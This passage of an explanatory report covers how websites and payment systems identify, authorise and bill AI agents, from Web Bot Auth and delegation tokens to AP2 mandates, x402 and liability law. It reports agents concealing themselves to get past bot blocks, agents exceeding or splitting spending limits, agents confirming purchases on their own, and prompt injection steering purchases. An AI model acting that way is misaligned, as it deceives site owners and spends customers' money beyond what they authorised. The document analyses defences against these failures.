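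Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which separate agent traffic from other traffic to a service. A channel could be a special interface or protocol, such as an MCP server that only agents use. It could also be part of the internet itself, such as a block of network addresses reserved for agents. They compare agent channels to Wi-Fi routers that put visitors on a guest network with fewer rights.

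A hotel with a separate channel for agents could count the bookings they make and apply special rules to them, such as more time to undo a mistake. It could also require each agent to identify itself, which is hard to demand on a page that people use too. If a harmful text began to spread from agent to agent, the hotel could close the channel.

These benefits depend on how many agents use the channel, because closing it wouldn't stop an agent that is clicking through the ordinary page. Other software may also use the channel, but Chan and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the channel's rules would apply to that software too. Lù and colleagues add that a site's owner could use a queue to limit how many agents are on the site at once and spread their visits over the day, so that a surge of agents wouldn't slow the page for people.

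### What site owners could lose

Hotels earn money from a booking however it is made, but a news site earns money when people look at its pages. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on how AI has weakened this business model. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler, a program that gathers pages automatically, fetched 73,000 pages for each visitor it sent back to a site. That July, Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allows them. These figures are about crawlers, not agents running errands, but they help explain why publishers may not want to make their pages easier for agents to use.

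Hotels and shops can also lose chances to sell extras. A guest changing a booking on a hotel's website sees offers of breakfast and a better room, which an agent skips by calling `change_booking`. Schultze and colleagues respond that owners already lose control when an agent reads the page and decides how to use it. Declared functions give some of that control back. This argument is strong if agents will use the site anyway, but weaker if the owner can keep them out.

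Owners who do take part will choose which functions to offer. *Intent to Experiment*, the notice of Chrome's WebMCP trial, predicts that they will automate "high-value workflows". A hotel has more reason to offer a function for booking a room than one for claiming a refund, so an agent may still need the ordinary page to claim a refund. Chan and colleagues warn that companies funded by advertising could also favour protocols that make advertisements hard for agents to block.

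Some website owners already have an incentive to accommodate agents. Salkever reports that AI bots made 11.6% of more than 10 million requests to the documentation site of the payments company Adyen. Most of the generative-AI traffic came from assistants helping programmers, and Adyen responded by publishing plain-text versions of its pages. Adyen sells payment services, so it can benefit when a programmer's assistant finds the right instructions, even if no person visits the page.

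Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should have the same access and obligations as the person it represents. It would state whom it represents and what it intends to do, and sites would limit its request rate instead of blocking it. But many pages make money from their visitors' attention, which an agent can't supply on a person's behalf. Bandara and colleagues suggest subscriptions measured in tokens, with a free tier, but publishers would still have to agree on a price.

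### Competing standards and large companies

A standard is of little use to a hotel if half of its guests' agents use a different one. Some competing protocols have merged. IBM's protocol for communication between agents became part of A2A in August 2025, and the foundation that hosts both A2A and MCP assigns them different functions. New versions of a protocol can still divide its users. Ghumare notes that an agent using version 0.3 of A2A can't work with a version 1.0 agent unless the newer agent's operator also advertises version 0.3. MCP's maintainers now promise to announce the removal of a feature at least twelve months in advance.

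MCP standardises how an agent calls a function, but not what the functions are. For example, Lù and colleagues note that the MCP servers for GitHub and GitLab, two code-hosting services, both have a function for fetching a file but require different information to identify the project. A program written for only one server would fail with the other. The difference matters less to a model that can read both descriptions, although every such difference gives it another chance to make a mistake.

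Large companies have more influence over some of these standards than over others. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) describes WebMCP as a joint effort by Microsoft and Google. As of August, W3C's architecture reviewers had marked it as missing "multi-stakeholder support". The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group warned in a discussion document that early adoption could make the design permanent before others had a say. A neutral foundation, such as the one that hosts MCP and A2A, prevents any one company from changing a protocol alone, but it doesn't ensure that small hotels or their guests have a voice, because standards work takes time and specialists.

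### Agents that can use ordinary pages

The best agents now do about as well through a screen as through an API on many tasks, which weakens the original case for special interfaces. But some of the reasons Lù and colleagues give for building them don't depend on how capable agents are. An agent that can operate every button on a hotel's page still has all of the guest's permissions there, and its visits still cost the hotel money. Commands are also still much faster than using a screen when they cover the task.

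As agents get better at using ordinary pages, their developers have less reason to adopt anything new. Chan and colleagues therefore consider agent channels time-sensitive, because agents that struggle with ordinary pages have more to gain from switching. They suggest keeping strict rate limits for everyone on the human page and setting looser ones on the agent channel. Agents that need to work quickly would then have a reason to use the channel, but one that doesn't could stay on the human page, work at a human pace and pass for a person.

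## Proving who is acting and on whose authority

An agent that works at a human pace can pass for a person because most sites check identity only once, at login. Sites use the login to answer four questions at once: whether the visitor is a person, which person it is, which software is acting, and what that software may do. When someone types her own password, the site can treat all four as settled. It assumes her browser does only what she tells it to, and it lets her do whatever her account allows.

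Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find free days in her calendar and book a trip for under $500. If she gives it her airline password, the airline will record the agent's actions as hers, as the shoe shop did. The airline doesn't learn which program is acting or that she set a limit, so the agent could book a $3,000 flight. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that people now commonly share their credentials with agents. This makes it harder to establish afterwards who approved a transaction.

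An agent that stays within its authority can still cause harm if a service can't identify which software is acting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal as the doctor. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so its diagnosis ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. With information about the agent's limitations, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

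### CAPTCHAs, bot detection and robots.txt

CAPTCHAs address only the first question. Chan and colleagues call them unreliable, citing studies from 2020 to 2023, before the large recent gains in agents' ability to use computers. They still suggest CAPTCHA-like tests as a stopgap for sites that can't require identification, but such tests work only while agents behave differently from people. Even a perfect test wouldn't prevent the traveller from solving the puzzle herself and letting the agent continue.

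Sites also look for signs of software in the User-Agent string, the text in which a browser or bot names itself, and in the IP address, which shows where on the network a request comes from. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why neither is good evidence. Anyone can copy another program's string, and an honest agent that runs on Chrome's software may present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly. An address in a data centre may identify only the company that rents out the machines. Nor can sites realistically block all software. Machines make 57.4% of requests, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), and they include the search engines that bring most sites their visitors.

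A robots.txt file lists the pages on a site that crawlers should not visit. The owner can exclude a specific crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, by name, but the file can't stop a program that ignores it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records how 30 prominent agents handled these conventions at the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
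| No clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access the web | 16 |
| Publish a stable User-Agent string and their IP addresses | 7 |
| Use a Chrome-like string and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| State that their crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test how the agents behaved, so a missing statement doesn't prove misconduct. A Chrome-like string doesn't prove that an agent is in disguise either, because an agent inside the traveller's own browser would normally send that browser's string from her home IP address. But some developers do promote concealment. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

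Perplexity argues that its assistant may ignore robots.txt when it fetches a page for a user, because a human assistant would do the same. The argument has some force, since robots.txt is meant for crawlers and the user could have opened the page herself, but it doesn't justify hiding who is making the request. Staufer and colleagues note that Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers evading blocks, and that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

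### Signed requests

The one agent in the index that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A signature is better evidence than a User-Agent string because others can't easily forge it. Web Bot Auth, the protocol that Meunier and Major describe, uses a pair of matching keys. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. Each request then goes through four steps:

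1. The agent signs the name of the site it is contacting and attaches the signature, its expiry time and the address of the public key.
2. The site fetches the public key from that address or uses a saved copy.
3. The site checks that the signature matches the key and hasn't expired.
4. The site applies its own policy for that operator's address, such as allowing, slowing or blocking the request.

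A valid signature proves that the signer held the operator's private key. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that a user approved the action. Meunier and Major deliberately leave user authentication, authorisation and delegation out of the protocol. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and set up a new one. The protocol therefore mainly helps honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

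Signatures also have weaknesses. The simplest kind covers only the site's name, so anyone who intercepts one can reuse it for any request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and an agent can narrow the signature to a single page. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its list, but sites may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until their saved copies of the list expire.

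Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, adopted their draft on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

A large operator's signature covers everyone who uses its agent, so if one customer abuses a booking site, the site may have to choose between blocking all of them and blocking none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that servers can identify the intermediary but not the user behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now act on one account behind a shared agent by using a hashed user ID, a code that stands for the account without naming its owner. Users could lose privacy if an operator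 gave every site the same code, because the sites could combine their records of each user. Giving each site a different code would make this harder.

### Granting access through OAuth

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to her account at another. To let the agent read her calendar, the traveller logs in on the calendar company's own page, so the agent never receives her password. A consent screen then shows what the agent is requesting, such as permission to see her events. If she agrees, the calendar company issues a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The company allows only the actions in the token's scope, the permissions she approved. She can cancel the token later without changing her password.

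Scopes are often broad. Permission to "manage bookings" may be acceptable in an ordinary travel app, where the traveller presses a button and programmers have already decided what that button does. An agent chooses its own steps, perhaps days after she clicked "Allow", and the same scope could let it cancel every trip she has planned. NIST warns that agents with broad access may take unexpected routes to a goal and do damage on the way, such as deleting whole datasets.

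OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent at the consent screen, but not afterwards. *AI Identity* (2026) objects to this assumption, but South and colleagues point out that OAuth was meant to let access continue while the user is offline, which is why a calendar app can update overnight. The difficulty for the traveller is that she has to approve the agent's access before anyone knows how the agent will use it.

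The agent could ask the user for each new permission, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. More precise permissions would reduce the number of requests. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer permissions than the usual scopes, so a token could cover one booking up to a certain price.

Tokens can also leak, and anyone who obtains an ordinary one can use it. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief can't use a copied reference, and the owner can cancel the reference without replacing the credential.

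### Delegating a $500 trip

South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, so that a service can check the person, the agent and the permission separately. The traveller logs in to an identity provider and registers her agent there. The agent then carries references to three tokens:

- The *user's ID token* identifies the traveller, as in an ordinary login.
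- The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token* refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The traveller signs it.

She would probably want to write her limits in ordinary language, but a phrase like "private emails" is too vague for software to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate her words into fixed rules, which she reviews before they take effect. They would base the rules mainly on resources, such as accounts, files and websites, because ordinary software can enforce these limits even if someone tricks the agent. They leave the reliability of the translation to later work.

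For the trip, the token might let the agent read the calendar and book travel for less than $500 before Friday. The table shows what each party could check with this token.

| Party | Can verify | Can't verify from the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar company | The agent may read this traveller's events | What the agent will do with them |
| Booking site | The agent acts for her, may book travel, and has found a fare within the limit | Whether the trip suits her, or what the agent has spent on other sites |
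| Agent's operator | Which requests the agent sent and which permission it used | Whether the booking site handled them correctly |
| Traveller | What she authorised and, if the site sends a receipt, what the agent booked | Why the agent chose that trip |

The calendar company doesn't need to know her budget, so she could issue two tokens. South and colleagues similarly recommend separate credentials for work and private life, to keep an assistant from using work documents to fill in personal forms.

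Valid tokens don't guarantee a good booking. A hostile web page might trick the agent into buying a $480 ticket to the wrong city, and the booking site's checks would all succeed. Reyzelman (2026) makes the general point in *Intent, Not Identity* that an agent's identity can establish who is making a request but not whether to grant it. Loosemore (2026) therefore recommends a third check in *Know Your Agent*, after the operator's signature and the customer's permission. The service would apply its own caps and ask the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible. It would then send her a receipt so that she could challenge the result.

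### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

The traveller may run several copies of the same agent, and each may visit many sites. An OAuth token works for one service, so it can't show that the agent causing trouble on a hotel's site is the one that caused trouble on an airline's. Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of infrastructure that would go further.

*Identity binding* means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, as internet providers can share customer information in a criminal investigation. Binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars with synthetic music and multiple fake accounts.

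An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent, as a tail number identifies one aircraft. If that copy creates sub-agents and splits a harmful task among them, the ID could link their actions to the original. The ID could also help attackers, who might use leaked records of an agent's activity to learn which sites it visits and plant malicious instructions there.

*Certification* attaches verifiable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive data after a task. These claims are only as reliable as the organisation that makes them. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek one. Some properties may also be impossible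 to certify, such as whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

### An agent that delegates to another agent

The traveller's agent might hand the hotel booking to a second agent, which asks a third to negotiate the price. If the first agent passes on its token, the hotel sees the traveller's permission but not which agent is using it. *AI Identity* reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who granted it. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, but Meunier and Major specify that these don't express delegation or consent.

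*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to check the whole chain. No agent could pass on more authority than it has. If S_k is the set of permissions that the k-th agent holds, the rule is

S_{k+1} ⊆ S_k.

This works well for permissions such as reading a calendar, since an agent without that permission can't give it to another. It is not enough for a budget. If the first agent has a $500 limit, it could give two others $300 each, and together they could spend $600. Checking each chain separately wouldn't detect this, because each amount is below the limit, so someone would have to keep a running total across the branches.

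Cancellation is also harder, because word that the traveller has changed her mind has to reach every service that might still accept the third agent's token. The proposal recommends time limits on each delegation and allows services to cap the length of the chain, which would limit the damage if a cancellation arrives late. Even a complete chain would show only who authorised whom, so the hotel still wouldn't know what the agents had told one another or whether the third one had understood the request.

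### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to find out how far existing identity standards can solve these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 February, outlined a possible project. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations use agents, which standards they follow, and how they identify, authorise and audit agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a talk about them.

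Fisher and Galluzzo, whose blog post draws on those comments, think companies can already meet many of their needs with existing standards, by giving each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Consumers' agents are harder to handle, because a shop or airline has little control over which agent a customer uses and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

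NIST has not yet produced a standard or a demonstration. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and NIST now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". It still describes the project as "potential", whereas the talk's listing calls it planned.

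### Privacy and exclusion

Each of these measures makes agents more accountable by creating records about the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity can endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. A central identity provider may also be able to see which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues note that another kind of credential would let the traveller share only the facts a service needs, but companies would have to do more work to adopt it. Meunier and Major recommend against assigning signing keys to individual people. This protects users but leaves sites without a direct way to hold a particular user responsible.

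Personhood credentials, which Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, would let someone prove that she is human without revealing her name. An issuer confirms that she is a real person and gives her a credential, which she can show to other sites. If each person can get only one, nobody can use the system to pose as a thousand people. South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that a forum could admit an agent because it acts for a real person. But the credential can't show who is using it, and its owner could lend or sell it.

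Any such requirement excludes people who can't or won't meet it, including those without the documents an issuer demands. It can also exclude agents that nobody meant to ban. South and colleagues cite Australia's age limit for social media, where checks based on identity documents or face scans may block an adult's agent.

Loosemore recommends that sites refuse unsigned agents that arrive through a channel for software, with the rule "No signature, no entry". Meunier and Major argue against refusing unsigned requests in ordinary web traffic, where most requests carry no signature, because a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing one, including whether it is a person or a program. Applying Loosemore's rule to all traffic would lock out ordinary visitors as well as small developers' agents.

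Loosemore accepts that some agents will work inside a customer's own session and be indistinguishable from her, so he also wants limits on the actions. A booking site could require confirmation of any fare above $500 without needing to know whether the traveller or her agent had clicked. The request would have to go to her phone or somewhere else outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could confirm the purchase itself.

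## Payments made by agents

An online card payment contains no record of what the customer meant to buy, so the shop and the bank that issued her card infer her consent from other evidence, such as her knowing the card number, expiry date and security code. For some payments, the bank also checks that she is present by sending a one-time code or a fingerprint request to her phone, through a system called 3-D Secure. Fraud-scoring software compares her device, location and typing with her usual behaviour. She can later dispute the charge, and the bank can take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback.

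All of this evidence is weaker when an agent pays. Knowing the card number shows only that the customer once gave it to the agent, or that someone stole it. The presence check stops an agent that shops while the customer sleeps, unless the agent can read her messages and enter the code itself, in which case the check doesn't show that she is present. An honest agent that fills in a form within a second from a data centre looks much like a thief's script, so fraud scoring may reject it. In a dispute, neither "I bought this" nor "I didn't" quite describes what happened. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* notes that shops also have to know whether the agent carried out the customer's instructions correctly, a problem they didn't have with human buyers.

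### Mandates in AP2

A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google built its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) around mandates and launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance now develops the standard.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. The agent shows this mandate to the wallet that holds the customer's card, and the card network and the shop's payment processor can check it too. The wallet can therefore approve the price without learning what the customer is buying.

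Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions that a later purchase must meet. A customer who is present signs the closed mandates herself. If she expects to be away, she signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones that must meet their conditions.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every model as a potential attacker, including the one in the customer's own agent. They require the customer to approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no model involved. Ordinary software must also do all the checking.

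### A $120 purchase under a $150 limit

Suppose a customer wants a certain model of running shoe once it costs $150 or less, and she won't be available when the price drops. With AP2 and a card, the purchase goes through six steps:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair, in either of two colours, from either of two shops, for at most $150. The customer reads them on the trusted surface and signs with a fingerprint. She can refuse.
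2. A week later, one shop cuts the price to $120. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it. The shop can refuse to deal with the agent.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket. If its developer has put the signing key under the control of ordinary code, that code can refuse to sign a purchase that breaks the conditions.
4. The wallet checks that $120 is within the limit and that the shop is on the list, then releases a payment token for this purchase. The wallet or the card network can refuse.
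5. The shop checks that the basket matches the mandate. It can refuse, or it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the purchase herself.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the bank approves the payment. Either can refuse, and the bank can ask the customer to confirm through 3-D Secure.

No money moves until the last step, so the customer can stop the purchase before then by cancelling the mandate, if her agent's software lets her. AP2 recommends this feature but doesn't require it. Afterwards, the shop can refund her or the bank can reverse the payment through a chargeback, as with any card payment. The signed mandates and receipts give both sides better evidence of what each saw, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

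A hijacked agent could get around the $150 limit by presenting the same mandate to both shops at once and buying two pairs for $240, with each payment under the limit. AP2 forbids agents to do this, but it doesn't require wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates, though they may. A separate budget field caps the total for repeated purchases, but like the traveller's $500 budget, it requires someone to keep a running total. The documentation also defines the limit in cents, so $150 should appear as 15000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. If two programs used different units, a $150 limit could become $1.50 or $15,000.

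### One-time tokens and the card networks

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) uses a simpler record. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes it as an open standard from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. When someone buys shoes in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the buyer's card details to the shop's payment processor along with an allowance. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the allowance to one shop and one checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token that works once, within those limits. Stripe was the first processor to support ACP, and Adyen's *Delegated payment spec* uses the same fields for the amount and the single use.

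OpenAI must also send at least one risk signal, such as a score for card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers. The processor can use this in place of the customer's typing and mouse movements. But the sample request contains no signature from the customer, so the processor relies on OpenAI's assurance that she approved the purchase. The shop remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*.

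Visa and Mastercard have adapted for agents the tokens that already replace card numbers in many online payments. The Universal Commerce Protocol blog explains that Visa's programme lets a customer set a spending cap in advance and includes the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, issues "Agentic Tokens". According to KYE Protocol's *Agent purchasing*, Mastercard and Google announced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, which is aligned with AP2 and links the customer's identity and instruction to the agent's action in one record.

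In September 2026, Reuters reported that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ wallet network, had launched a "Know-Your-Agent" initiative to develop common standards for recognising agents. The companies' joint statement, Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), says more tentatively that they have begun to collaborate and will "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". They want to agree on certification requirements, monitor agents' transactions continuously, and link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business. Each network will still verify agents and make decisions itself, so Mastercard could reject an agent that Visa accepts.

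### The same purchase through x402

x402 attaches a payment to a web request. Its name comes from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and sites rarely used. Buyers usually pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The system suits very small payments, such as a cent for a page of data, but a shop could also use it to sell the shoes:

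1. The agent sends its order, and the shop's server replies with code 402, the price of $120 and the address to pay. The shop can refuse to sell.
2. The agent's wallet signs a payment of exactly $120, and the agent repeats the order with the signature attached. The wallet can refuse.
3. The server checks the signature, either itself or through a third party called a facilitator. If the check fails, the server rejects the order.
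4. The server or the facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, which records the transfer. The network rejects it if the wallet holds too little money.

This exchange doesn't include the customer's $150 limit. Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents, notes in *Agentic Payments & Settlement* that spending controls depend on the systems built around x402. If her wallet has no limit, nobody else involved in the payment knows that she wanted one.

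After the last step, only the shop can return the money, by sending a new payment. The facilitator can't, because it never holds the funds, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, notes that the base specification defines three messages but no lifecycle for what comes before and after them, such as a reversal. The lack of a reversal process may suit a seller of one-cent pages, for whom a single dispute would cost more than the sale, but it suits the buyer of $120 shoes much less. AP2 can use x402 as its payment method, which would add the $150 limit and the signed evidence, but not a bank that could reverse the charge.

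### Use in late 2026

In October 2025, Visa announced in its *V Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it was powering live agent transactions. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that a year later Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected to double that number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions that year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agent transactions to remain "very small" relative to the whole business over the next four quarters. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents accounted for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. If those figures are right, the average purchase through an agent is about half the size of the average online purchase.

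People make larger purchases through Muse, Meta's personal agent. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up in a month and a half. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, and the average purchase is over $200. Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week. Meta didn't give the number of purchases, so the total spent through Muse can't be calculated from these figures. According to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026), Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. That would give Meta an interest in completed sales that its users may not share.

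Muse's users still approve each purchase. Muse pays through Link, a Stripe wallet that shows the total in the chat for approval and hides the card details from Muse. If a shop doesn't accept Link, Muse receives a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. This fits McInerney's view, in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), that people have adopted AI for shopping sooner than for paying. In a September survey by Visa (2026), only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

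Payment companies are still adding ways for agents to pay. In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Shops don't have to accept such payments. Amazon, for example, objected to Perplexity's agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol also lets a business decline orders from a particular agent or decide case by case.

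### Three ways a purchase can go wrong

An agent *exceeds* its mandate if the purchase breaks one of the mandate's conditions, for example if the shoes cost $170.

An agent *misreads* its mandate if its own mistake leads to a purchase that meets every condition in the mandate but isn't what the customer asked for. For example, a customer asks for road-running shoes, the agent lists the trail version in the mandate, and she signs without noticing.

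An agent is *deceived* if the purchase meets every condition but the agent chose it because someone gave it false information. A fake shop might get onto the list of permitted sellers, take $120 and send nothing.

AP2's checks can catch a purchase only if it exceeds the mandate. Agents may misunderstand what the customer wants much more often than they exceed the mandate. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the customer didn't state all her needs at the start, and the models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best models failed 17.8%. These failures include suitable purchases that a model made without asking enough questions to justify the choice.

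### Who bears the loss

Payment law assigns losses mainly according to whether the customer authorised the payment. The main US and EU rules predate shopping agents, so applying them to purchases by agents is partly guesswork.

In the US, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and apparent authority can arise when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe the user may spend. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit didn't protect the cardholder. A customer who gives an agent her card number and a verbal limit is in a similar position, so she would probably have to pay the $170.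 A signed mandate would give her a better argument, because the wallet had access to the $150 limit and should have refused the payment.

US regulations have a similar rule for debit cards. If a customer gives someone her card or code, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Both rules refer to a "person", so a court might instead treat the agent as a tool and the payment as the customer's own, which would leave her no better off.

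In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive counts a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But the payer can bear the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details, and a bank might argue that giving them to an agent was negligent. For most online payments, EU rules also require two-factor authentication tied to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate that sets only a maximum price is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

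If the agent misreads the request, the customer has usually authorised the payment, so the bank owes her nothing and her protection depends on whether she can return the goods. EU consumers can return most things they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, so returning the trail shoes might cost only the postage. This right doesn't cover a flight or a hotel room booked for particular dates. The US has no general federal equivalent, so an American customer relies on the shop's policy. Some companies offer their own protection. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* reports that Link covers lost or damaged items that Muse buys and guarantees returns on eligible purchases.

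When an agent is deceived, whether the customer can get her money back depends on the kind of deception. US credit card law and the card networks' rules let her dispute goods that never arrived, no matter who chose them, so she could recover the $120 from the fake shop or its bank. If a hostile page tricks the agent into revealing her card number and a thief uses it, the thief's payments are unauthorised. But if an exaggerated sales claim leads the agent to buy a genuine but mediocre pair of shoes, she will probably have to keep them or return them at her own expense. With x402, she has no card issuer to ask for a refund in any of these cases.

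Shops face a different risk, because they generally bear the loss when a cardholder disputes an online payment as fraud. The bank usually bears it instead if the customer passed a 3-D Secure check, but an agent that pays while the customer is away may skip that check and leave the shop liable. AP2's mandates are intended as evidence that could help card networks set new rules on liability. Shops would gain a lot if the networks gave a mandate the same effect as a 3-D Secure check. Customers might lose, because someone who has signed a mandate for trail shoes can't easily claim later that she never agreed to buy them.

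### Spending limits and the checkout pause

A spending limit caps the cost of a mistake, whereas a pause at the checkout gives the customer a chance to prevent it. If an agent can make n purchases with a limit of L each and a total budget of B, then

maximum loss = the smaller of n × L and B.

Ten mandates of $150 each put $1,500 at risk unless the user also sets a budget. When she approved every purchase herself, the time this took limited how many she could make, so the pause for approval was what Surden calls a latent constraint. Open mandates remove that pause. AP2 has a field that can cap the number of purchases instead, but someone has to fill it in.

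The limit's main advantage is that ordinary code can enforce it even when the agent has been hijacked and the customer isn't paying attention. It doesn't stop bad purchases below $150, though, and a dishonest seller that learned of the limit could charge $149. AP2 makes the limit harder to discover by putting it in the payment mandate, which the seller doesn't need to see, but a careless agent could still reveal it while negotiating.

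If the agent pauses at checkout, the customer might notice the wrong shoes or an unfamiliar shop. She might also approve the purchase without reading, much as most people in the study by Tang and colleagues left the data-sharing box ticked. If the screen shows only the total, she would notice a price of $170 instead of $120, but not necessarily the wrong kind of shoe.

The pause can also make the agent miss a purchase. AP2's documentation gives the example of an agent told to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. The tickets could sell out while the agent waits for an answer. For shoes that the customer can return, a limit with a total budget is probably enough. The pause is more useful when nobody can undo the payment, as with a non-refundable flight or a large x402 transfer.

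## Laws written for human actors

The law treats a purchase as the customer's when she clicks "Buy" herself, but if her AI agent clicks, the actor in law might be the customer, the company that supplied the agent or, under rules that require intent, nobody. It can't be the agent, which has no legal standing and no money. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for a "person" or for "whoever" does something, and courts now have to decide how those words apply to agents. Their decisions affect whom a contract binds, who has broken a site's rules and who bears the loss from a bad payment.

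### Amazon's case against Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a US federal appeals court ruled on an AI agent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It concerns Comet, a browser that Perplexity makes and that runs on the customer's own computer. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant, which shops on Amazon in four steps:

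1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
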